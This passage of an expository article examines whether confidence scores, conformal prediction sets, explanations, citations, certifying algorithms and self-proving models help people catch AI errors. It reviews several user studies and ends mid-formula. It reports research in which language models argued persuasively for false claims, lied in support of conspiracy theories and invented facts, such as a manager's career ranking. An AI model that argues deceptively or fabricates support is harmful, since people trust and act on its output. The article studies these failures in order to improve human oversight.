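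A fourth group saw cards chosen the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with scores recalibrated using data from 302 other players. Recalibration reduced the largest violation of the condition from 0.20 to 0.12, but improved players' guesses by only about 2 points. The smaller gain is more relevant to developers, who can adjust a model's scores but usually can't choose what else the user sees.

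### Prediction sets, step by step

A model can return a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, instead of one answer with a score. The list is longer when the model is less certain. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time. It has nine past cases that the developer did not use to train the model. For each case, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the diagnosis that proved right, and subtracts it from 1. A high score therefore means that the model did badly. In order, the nine scores are

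0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

The threshold is then the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases and α is the allowed error rate. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 50%, heart failure 35% and a blood clot 15%, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 90%, the list contains only pneumonia.

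The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the old ones. The score of the new patient's right diagnosis is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the right diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the lists will then be long. It no longer applies if the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to treat different patients.

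As with the doctor's blood pressure forecasts, a guarantee on average is not a guarantee for each patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a list of diseases B and D at the 95% level as a 95% probability that the patient has B or D. That would be correct only if every list were equally reliable. If a method with an 80% guarantee gives a fifth of patients a list of every possible diagnosis, which can't be wrong, it needs to be right for only 75% of the others to reach 80% overall.

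The 80% is also an average over the different sets of past cases the hospital might have collected. With nine cases, about one hospital in five would get a threshold that puts the right diagnosis on the list less than 70% of the time. With 999 cases, nearly every hospital's lists would include it between 76% and 84% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the guarantee formally holds for any number.

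### Do prediction sets help people?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. People worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

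On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers (59.1% against 55.4% for emotions). The conformal sets were shorter on average, with 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and helped most when they contained only one. They did not consistently make people faster. The trial had no group that saw only the model's best answer, which would have been a strong comparison because on two of the tasks that answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. For emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time.

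In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared showing people a model's best answer and its probability with showing them a prediction set. In their study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Some images had severe distortions, such as blur or frost, that the model had not seen in training. On easy distorted images, people were right 89.6% of the time with the best answer and its probability, but only 79.5% with a prediction set, even though both always contained the right label. The results were different on hard distorted images, for which the model's best answer was almost always wrong.

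| Hard distorted images | No help | Best answer | Ten best answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (average 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (average 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets protected people from the model's wrong best answers, but the longest ones were no better than no help. The conformal guarantee also did not apply to the distorted images. The sets for these images still contained the right label 90% of the time because they grew so long, which might not happen with other kinds of change.

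People may be more accurate when they must choose from the model's prediction set than when they can also answer outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. Some people had to pick from the prediction set, while others could also choose "Other" and give a different answer. Those who had to pick from the set were consistently more accurate over the range of useful settings. The most likely reason is that the others too often chose "Other" when the set contained the right answer.

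The restriction makes some errors certain. If a doctor must choose from lists that contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, she will be wrong about one patient in 20, including some whom she would have diagnosed correctly without the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this kind of harm. Specialists with information that the model lacks may also have better reasons to choose an answer outside the list than people sorting pictures of everyday objects.

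A list also gives less guidance than a set of reliable probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a list is not fully defined. A list with pneumonia and a blood clot doesn't show whether the two are equally likely or pneumonia is five times as likely, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to give a blood thinner.

Two medical studies examined what the lists contained, but not whether they help doctors. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list included the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's best answer was wrong. That figure means little without the length of the lists, because a list of every possible label would always include the right one. One patient's list contained three breast cancer types that differed mainly in a protein called HER2,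 a sign that the patient needed another test before treatment. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the labels that several experts had given the same images. The lists reliably contained the right class but often added unlikely ones.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can also apply Chow's rule to its own confidence and withhold doubtful answers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most leading models seldom decline, so they answer more questions but make more errors. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time declines enough questions to reduce its error rate to 5% of the answers it gives. Out of 100 questions, it would give at most 37 right answers and about 2 wrong ones. It would decline the other 61 or so, even though it had the right answer to at least 38 of them.

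Withholding answers in this way could still be worthwhile. The programmer loses 100 hours to a wrong program, and writing one by hand takes her 8. If she accepted everything from such a model, she would lose 25 hours per task. If the model withheld answers and she wrote the missing programs herself, she would lose about 6.9 hours per task, slightly less than the 8 she would spend without it.

The image-labelling experiment by Dongping Zhang and colleagues suggests that people can also benefit when a model withholds its answer. On the hard distorted images, those who saw the model's best answer did 7 to 11 percentage points worse than those with no help. But the system would have had to detect those images to withhold its answers, and the model's probabilities were least reliable on that kind of input.

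Declining also leaves the hardest cases to the user, who may find them hard too, as the workers predicting incomes did. The cautious model still gives about 39 answers, and nothing marks the two that are wrong, so a user who can't accept either error has to check them all.

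## Do explanations and sources help people catch wrong answers?

A confidence score may help a user choose which outputs to check, but it doesn't make checking easier. Explanations and sources might, but Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can improve a decision only by letting people verify the answer, and that few explanations do.

Their main example of an explanation that helps people catch wrong answers is the path a model draws through a maze. Someone who traces the path can do better with the model than either would alone, even if the model is often wrong, because they only have to solve the mazes where its path fails.

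Fok and Weld compare the path through the maze to the certificates that define NP, a class of yes-or-no problems in computer science. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially long with the best known methods, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The comparison is only an analogy, because a computer can also solve a maze quickly. For a person, though, following a path is much less work than finding one.

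A small change to the question can make the same explanation nearly useless. If the person wants to know which of a maze's three exits is nearest, a path to the model's choice doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. The person would still have to trust that the paths shown are the shortest, unless the maze has only one route to each exit.

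Researchers have mostly tested a different kind of explanation, a list or display of the features that most influenced the model. For a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, the list might include age and past arrests. It describes how the model reached its forecast, but nobody can use it to work out the right answer, partly because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

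Highlighted words have a similar weakness. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights look convincing, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so only someone who reads the whole review will catch the mistake. A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer. A person who notices the bad reasoning may reject the answer, and at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

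### Plausible, faithful and checkable explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between plausible explanations, which make sense to the reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld focus on a third quality, whether the reader can use the explanation to check the answer.

Suppose Bob asks for the value of a long expression, and the model answers 42 and adds five lines that simplify it. The lines are plausible if they read like a competent solution. They are faithful if the model reached 42 by those steps rather than by recalling a similar exercise. They are checkable if Bob can confirm that each line equals the one before. If he can, 42 is right even if the model found it another way. The numerical weights of a large linear model, by contrast, are perfectly faithful, but no one could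 work through them all to check a single answer.

Fok and Weld therefore call faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, which goes a little too far. A faithful explanation can show that the model had a bad reason for its answer, and the answer is then less likely to be right. The images in Jabbour's X-ray experiment offered this kind of evidence, though most clinicians made little use of it. Fok and Weld accept that people sometimes benefit when the exposed fault is glaring, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung. Like a low confidence score, such an explanation gives the user a reason to doubt the answer without settling whether it is right. Fok and Weld's rule still holds if "verifying" includes gathering any evidence about the answer, but that definition makes the rule hard to contradict. The more useful version of their claim is that explanations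 help much more when they make the answer easy to check.

Plausibility alone is a poor guide, because language models can argue persuasively for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of argument changed average belief substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. However, arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments.

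### The experimental record

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 results from published studies. They classified each explanation by whether it let people verify the model's answer, and noted whether people using the model did better than both people alone and the model alone.

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Results | People with the model beat both |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
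| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people who saw only the model's answer and confidence also did better than either people or the model alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, after the results were known. In many of the failures, the model was much more accurate than the people, so people using the model would have had trouble beating the model alone, whatever the explanation. One of the five successes is also doubtful. It comes from a trivia quiz study, which an earlier paper by Fok, Weld and other colleagues listed among those where the model alone did better than people with the model. The quiz study did not report the model's exact accuracy on the questions it used, which may be why the two papers differ.

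*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The experiment had 1,626 participants and used questions on which the model was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the model were right 88% of the time.

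No type of explanation clearly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The law explanations had this effect even though they were well written. They came from an exam preparation book and from one of the researchers, who wrote an equally polished argument for each wrong option.

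The book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves, and so learned to rely on the model less.

### The effort of checking

People needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so the highlighted words could save them little work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why so many experiments found no benefit. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may reasonably skip the check. In the programmer's calculation, a useful explanation lowers c, the effort of a check.

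In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it made them do so less often. Writing out the same path as directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help in mazes of any size, presumably because the directions took so much effort to follow.

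People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. They accepted fewer wrong maze exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. Extra effort helps in a maze because anyone can follow a path, but the bonus that Agarwal and colleagues offered radiologists made no clear difference.

Whenever the AI was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall, so a careful person could always find the error. Errors are seldom this visible when a language model invents a fact. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But the program that coloured the path had already checked for crossings, so it could have rejected the wrong answers itself.

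### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations that could themselves be false. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were true. Some participants had no help. Others saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, or both. The last group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The verdict in the single explanations was correct for 78% of the claims.

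People were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with the passages, and 59% without help. An explanation took about one minute per claim to read, and the passages took two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference between claims the model judged correctly and claims it got wrong.

| Help | People's accuracy when the model's verdict was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
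|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Those who caught the error did so most often by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then described just that. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

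Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made them less accurate when the model's verdict was right. The model could usually argue well for the wrong side, inventing a fact if necessary. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth in career wins among baseball managers, but the model supported a claim that he ranked third by stating that he did.

The results for the passages also complicate Fok and Weld's argument. The passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims, so people could usually have verified the answer. Yet they were less accurate than the model, which was right 78% of the time. They still had to find the right sentences among nearly 1,900 words and interpret them correctly. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences between the groups may be due to chance.

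### An article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studied a similar choice in a task closer to office work. They gave 162 people tables of information that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table answered five questions, such as where a study took place, what threatened the animal and what the researchers had found. Participants had to mark each answer correct or incorrect.

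The AI system had made no mistakes in these answers, so the researchers asked the model for "plausible but incorrect" ones and used them to make about 30% of the answers wrong. In one table, for instance, they changed a study's location from Scotland to Alberta. One group of 54 people could open the full article. Another group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

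| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of people's judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

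The last two rows follow from the first two if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations clearly caught fewer wrong answers. They missed about 18 of every 30, while people with the full article missed about 8. The people with explanations were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

Explanations would save about 34 minutes per 100 answers compared with the full article, but they would let through ten more errors. The time saved is not worth the extra errors if each one does more than a few minutes' worth of harm, unless rejecting right answers is also very wasteful. The passages were a better compromise because they saved about 21 minutes without letting more errors through. But people who used them rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough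 evidence.

All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. A summary may combine details from several parts of an article, so a short extract or explanation can easily leave out the wrong one.

The comparison also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose only 2% of answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. People with explanations would then make about 3 mistakes per 100 answers. People with the full article would make 9 or 10, but nearly all of these would be rejections of right answers. People with explanations would still accept more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. So explanations would be the better choice for a table where an occasional error is harmless, but the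 full article would be better for a table of drug doses.

The experiment may understate how much explanations can help. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes it argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to trust it, and a model told to look for errors might have helped them more. The participants were also members of the public recruited online. People who compile such tables for a living may know better where to look and care more about the result.

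### Citations and evidence beside the answer

Many chatbots now add links to their answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to type in ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers found relevant pages to cite by searching Google for the answer, but gave some participants random links from other people's questions instead.

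Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation raised trust about as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People checked the citations for only about one in ten answers (193 of 1,976). Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address, and the study did not record whether anyone read the page. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

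People who checked citations generally reported less trust, but the study can't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they were already suspicious. It does show that a citation can make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never look at the source. It didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it isn't evidence that citations made people accept more errors. Even a web address that looks relevant may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, just as a legal brief may cite a real court decision that doesn't support its argument.

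People look at evidence much more often when they can open it beside the model's answer than when they have to follow a link to an outside source. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could use the verdict or do more research, and for each claim they could click to open two documents beside the verdict. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

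In this setting, explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance. People used the model's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. These differences could be due to chance. Unlike most explanations in the other experiments, these pointed to particular parts of the evidence, so people could compare the explanations with the evidence. Some participants wrote that they had found errors in the model's logic this way.

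But the explanations made people look at less of the evidence. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents in 83% of cases, compared with 55% to 57% for those with one. This did little harm with two short documents and a task that encouraged caution, since participants could choose "more research" without having to do any. It could matter more with long documents, where the quotes in an explanation can be selective and few readers will look for what is left out.

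Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from documents, and participants tried to guess from the format and language whether each document was reliable. Some gave more weight to documents that contained statistics, although they could not tell where the numbers came from.

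## How can a model prove that one answer is right?

People who read an explanation or a source have to judge for themselves whether it supports the answer, and in the experiments they often judged wrongly. For some tasks, a program can return extra information that reduces the check to routine arithmetic. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys such programs. A certifying algorithm returns an output with a witness, the paper's word for a certificate. A second, much simpler program, the checker, uses the witness to accept or reject the output.

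### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Euclid's method finds it by repeated division. For 84 and 30, the steps are

84 = 2 × 30 + 24
30 = 1 × 24 + 6
24 = 4 × 6 + 0.

The last remainder before zero is the answer, 6. An ordinary program returns only this number. An extended version of the method also tracks how each remainder comes from 84 and 30. The first line gives 24 = 84 − 2 × 30. Substituting that into the second line gives 6 = 30 − 24 = 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3, so the program returns −1 and 3 as the witness.

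The checker confirms that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6 and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Together, these facts prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

Suppose a faulty program returns 12. It can supply numbers that give the correct sum, since 84 × (−2) + 30 × 6 = 12, but the checker rejects the answer because 12 does not divide 30. If the program returns 3 instead, the answer passes the division test because 3 divides both numbers, but it fails the sum test. Both 84 and 30 are multiples of 6, so adding multiples of them always gives a multiple of 6, which 3 is not. Every other wrong answer fails at least one of these two tests.

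The user needs to follow only this short argument, and doesn't need to know how the program found −1 and 3 or the theorem that such a pair exists for any two numbers. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, make this part of the definition. A valid witness must exist exactly when the output is right, an elementary proof must show why a valid witness makes the output right, and checking the witness must be trivial.

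### Certificates for harder questions

McConnell and colleagues describe a certificate for shortest routes that also works for Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, where a path to each exit doesn't show which exit is nearest. The program writes a whole number, 0 or more, on every reachable square as its distance from the start. The checker confirms that the start has 0, every other numbered square has a neighbour whose number is exactly one lower, and the numbers on neighbouring open squares differ by at most 1.

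If all this holds, the numbers are the true distances. For example, a square marked 20 is at least 20 steps from the start, because the number rises by at most 1 per step along any route. It is also at most 20 steps away, because someone standing on it can step to a 19, then an 18, and so on down to the start. A computer can check all 2,500 squares of a 50-by-50 maze almost instantly.

Mehlhorn and Näher became interested in certificates because of a bug. In 1991 they added a program to LEDA, their library of algorithms, to decide whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Users had believed the program partly because its method was well known to be correct, but the code contained a mistake that took days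 to find.

The program already returned a layout when it answered yes. Mehlhorn and Näher made it also return evidence for a no, in the form of one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. One of these is five points all joined to each other. Their first version was much slower on large networks than the program without certificates, and they needed some time to develop one that was equally fast.

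When a checker rejects, the user can't tell whether the output is wrong or only the witness is faulty. But if it accepts, bugs in the original program no longer matter for this output, and the checker is usually short enough to verify separately. *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* (Rizkallah) describes how researchers have proved several of LEDA's checkers correct with a proof assistant. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the same idea to programs that verify other software.

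McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They prove that every deterministic program has a certifying version in a weak sense, but their construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a large neural network, so a useful certificate for a model's output has to come from the task itself.

### Interactive proofs

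A witness is a single message, and some claims have no known witness short enough to check. A verifier who can ask questions may still be able to check such claims. In a standard example, a prover claims that two networks have different structures, so no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Trying every renaming is infeasible even for 30 points. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its points, shows the result to the prover, and asks which network it came from.

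If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either one, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. A prover with a false claim has a one in two chance of passing each round and less than a one in a million chance of passing 20. The verifier must keep its choices secret, because a prover who knew them could answer every question correctly.

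Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Amit and colleagues adapt their definition to a model's outputs. Here x is the input, F(x) is the right output, y is the output that someone offers, and V is the verifier. An interactive proof has two properties.

Completeness: there is an honest prover P* such that, for every x,
P( V accepts F(x) after questioning P* ) = 1.

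Soundness: for every prover P, every x and every y ≠ F(x),
P( V accepts y after questioning P ) ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error. It is about one in a million for 20 rounds of the network test, and zero for the greatest common divisor. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives a more general definition that allows the honest prover to fail sometimes, as long as its failure rate and the soundness error add up to less than 1. The verifier must also do less work than the honest prover, because otherwise it could do the task itself.

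Adi Shamir completed a theorem in the early 1990s showing that interactive proofs work for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With a prover's help, a fast verifier can check the answer, however long the computer would need to find it. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) summarises the theorem as covering any problem one could dream of solving.

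For example, a verifier can check Bob's answer of 42 primes up to 181 one number at a time, but if the limit had a hundred digits, the list of primes would not fit on any computer. By Shamir's theorem, an interactive proof of the count exists even then, but the honest prover may need an impossibly long time to answer the verifier's questions. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs in which the honest prover is fast too, and have found them for a narrower but still large class of problems.

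### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues use one model both to return an answer y and to convince a verifier V that y is right. The published version of their paper, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), calls a model self-proving if V accepts its answers often enough. The developer writes V by hand for the task and proves mathematically that it is sound.

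Completeness promises only that some ideal prover can convince V, and a learned model will fall short of that ideal. Its proof rate is

β = P( V accepts y ),

where x is a random input of the usual kind and y is the model's output for it. This average can fall sharply if a user's inputs are harder or stranger than usual.

Soundness doesn't depend on where x comes from. Bob may get fewer proofs if the questions are unfamiliar or someone has tampered with the model, but the chance that V accepts a wrong answer is still at most s.

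A high proof rate also implies high accuracy. V accepts an output in two kinds of case, when the output is right and when it is wrong, so

β = P( accepted and right ) + P( accepted and wrong ).

The proof rate β is the probability that the verifier V accepts the model's proof of its output. It is the sum of the probability that the output is right and accepted and the probability that it is wrong and accepted. The first is at most the model's accuracy, because some right outputs may lack a valid proof. The second is at most the soundness error s, because V accepts any wrong output with probability at most s. The accuracy is therefore at least β − s. A model with a proof rate of 90% and a verifier with a soundness error of 1% must be right at least 89% of the time.

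Soundness limits how often V accepts wrong outputs, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose s is 1%, and a very poor model is right on only 10 questions in 1,000 but proves all ten. V may also accept about 10 of the 990 wrong outputs, so half of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Making s smaller reduces this share. If V questions the model twice with fresh random choices and must accept both times, s falls to 0.01%, and V would accept a wrong output only about once in 10,000 questions.

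### Two ways to train a prover

Amit and colleagues train models either on transcripts that the verifier accepted or with the verifier's feedback. A transcript records everything that passes between an honest prover and the verifier. For the greatest common divisor, the developer runs the extended Euclidean algorithm on many pairs of numbers and records the results, such as "84, 30, 6, −1, 3". The model then learns to predict each symbol of the transcript from the ones before it, as a language model does with text.

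This training raises the chance that the model reproduces the recorded transcript exactly. That chance is a lower limit on the proof rate, because V accepts every recorded transcript and may accept others too. For 84 and 30, V would also accept 4 and −11, because 84 × 4 + 30 × (−11) = 6. Amit and colleagues prove that the training eventually produces a self-proving model, though under mathematical assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. In their theorem, the number of training examples that suffices grows with the square of the proof's length, so doubling the length quadruples that number.

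Transcripts can be hard to get if the honest prover is slow. The developer can sometimes work backwards by choosing a solution and then building a problem that it solves. But the model may learn the quirks of these constructed problems and do badly on others.

Training with the verifier's feedback needs no transcripts. The model answers a question and tries to prove its answer. Only if V accepts does the developer adjust the model, making that answer and proof more likely. On average, these adjustments move the model directly towards a higher proof rate. But V only accepts or rejects the finished attempt, so a model that never succeeds cannot improve this way. Amit and colleagues therefore start with a model that can already prove some of its answers after training on transcripts.

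They point out that developers of large language models have since widely adopted a version of this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This training does not always give users something to check, because the verifier can work by comparing outputs with a list of known answers, and a user with a new question has no such list.

### Results on one arithmetic task

In the experiment, small models with 6.3 million parameters learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Each model had to return the answer and two more numbers that prove it. Amit and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

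| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Accepted transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best model was trained on transcripts that also showed some of the steps of Euclid's method. V still checked only the final pair of numbers. The model also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than its transcripts showed, so it had not simply learned to copy the steps. Training runs of this kind took about 75 minutes each, whereas the run with verifier feedback took more than a month.

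Learning to prove made the models slightly less accurate, but much more useful to someone who must avoid errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the model trained only on answers gets about 2 wrong, and nothing shows which ones. The best prover gets about 14 wrong, but V rejects all of them. V accepts 960 answers, all correct, and rejects 26 other correct answers because they lack a valid proof.

As in the programmer's case, a missing proof is a stronger sign of an error when proofs are common. An answer that the best prover fails to prove is right about 65% of the time, compared with about 97% for the model trained on plain transcripts.

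The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to prove its answers, but the task was very easy and doesn't require a neural network. The extended Euclidean algorithm always returns the right answer with a certificate. The proof was also a single message, so the models never had to answer a verifier's questions. Each new task would need its own hand-written verifier and, with present methods, its own model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) adds that the approach covers only computations for which an interactive proof already exists.

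Hammond and Adam-Day train a second neural network as the verifier to avoid writing one by hand. They consider tasks such as checking a program against a description in everyday language, which may be impractical to turn into an exact specification. But a verifier that learned from examples may fail on an unfamiliar case, so good test results don't establish soundness against every prover. A person could act as verifier instead, though *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that classical theory assumes an algorithm that executes every check exactly.

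### Certificates from training data

Many models predict something that no verifier can compute, such as whether a drug will help a patient. For such predictions, *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate made up of a few training examples. Within a chosen family of rules, every rule that fits these examples must give the new case the same label.

Suppose a clinic records two blood measurements for each patient and whether a drug worked. The chosen family is linear rules, meaning rules that divide the chart of measurements with a straight line and predict success on one side. The drug worked for patients at (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6), and a new patient is at (3, 3), inside the triangle they form. Any straight line that puts all three patients on the success side also puts the whole triangle there, so every linear rule that fits these patients predicts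 success for the new one.

A user can check this by arithmetic. The new patient's measurements are a weighted average of the other three patients' measurements, with a weight of one half on the first and one quarter on each of the others. A linear rule gives each patient a score and predicts success if the score is positive. The new patient's score is the same weighted average of the other three scores, so it is positive if they all are.

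With more measurements, the relevant region is the convex hull of the successful cases, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the new case lies inside the hull, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that you can enclose it with at most one more successful case than there are measurements. A clinic with 20 measurements per patient and 100,000 records would need to show at most 21 records.

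The certificate proves the label only under two assumptions:

- some rule in the chosen family gives the right label in every case;
- the training data contain at most b wrong labels, where b is a number fixed in advance.

One triangle is enough only if b is zero. To allow for one wrong label, the clinic could show two triangles that share no corners and both contain the new patient. A line that put the new patient on the wrong side would also misplace at least one corner of each triangle, making at least two errors when only one is allowed.

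For some families of very simple rules, a certificate can require almost the whole dataset. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets wins. To prove that the last ticket is the winner without looking at it, someone has to show that the other 999 lost. Blum and colleagues calculate the worst-case certificate length for any family of rules.

Many cases also have no certificate at all until the dataset is very large. For a new case x, let ε be the lowest error rate of any rule in the family that gets x wrong. If ε is small, some rule is wrong about x and right about nearly everything else, and only rare examples can rule it out. Blum and colleagues prove that a dataset of about

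( b + d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε

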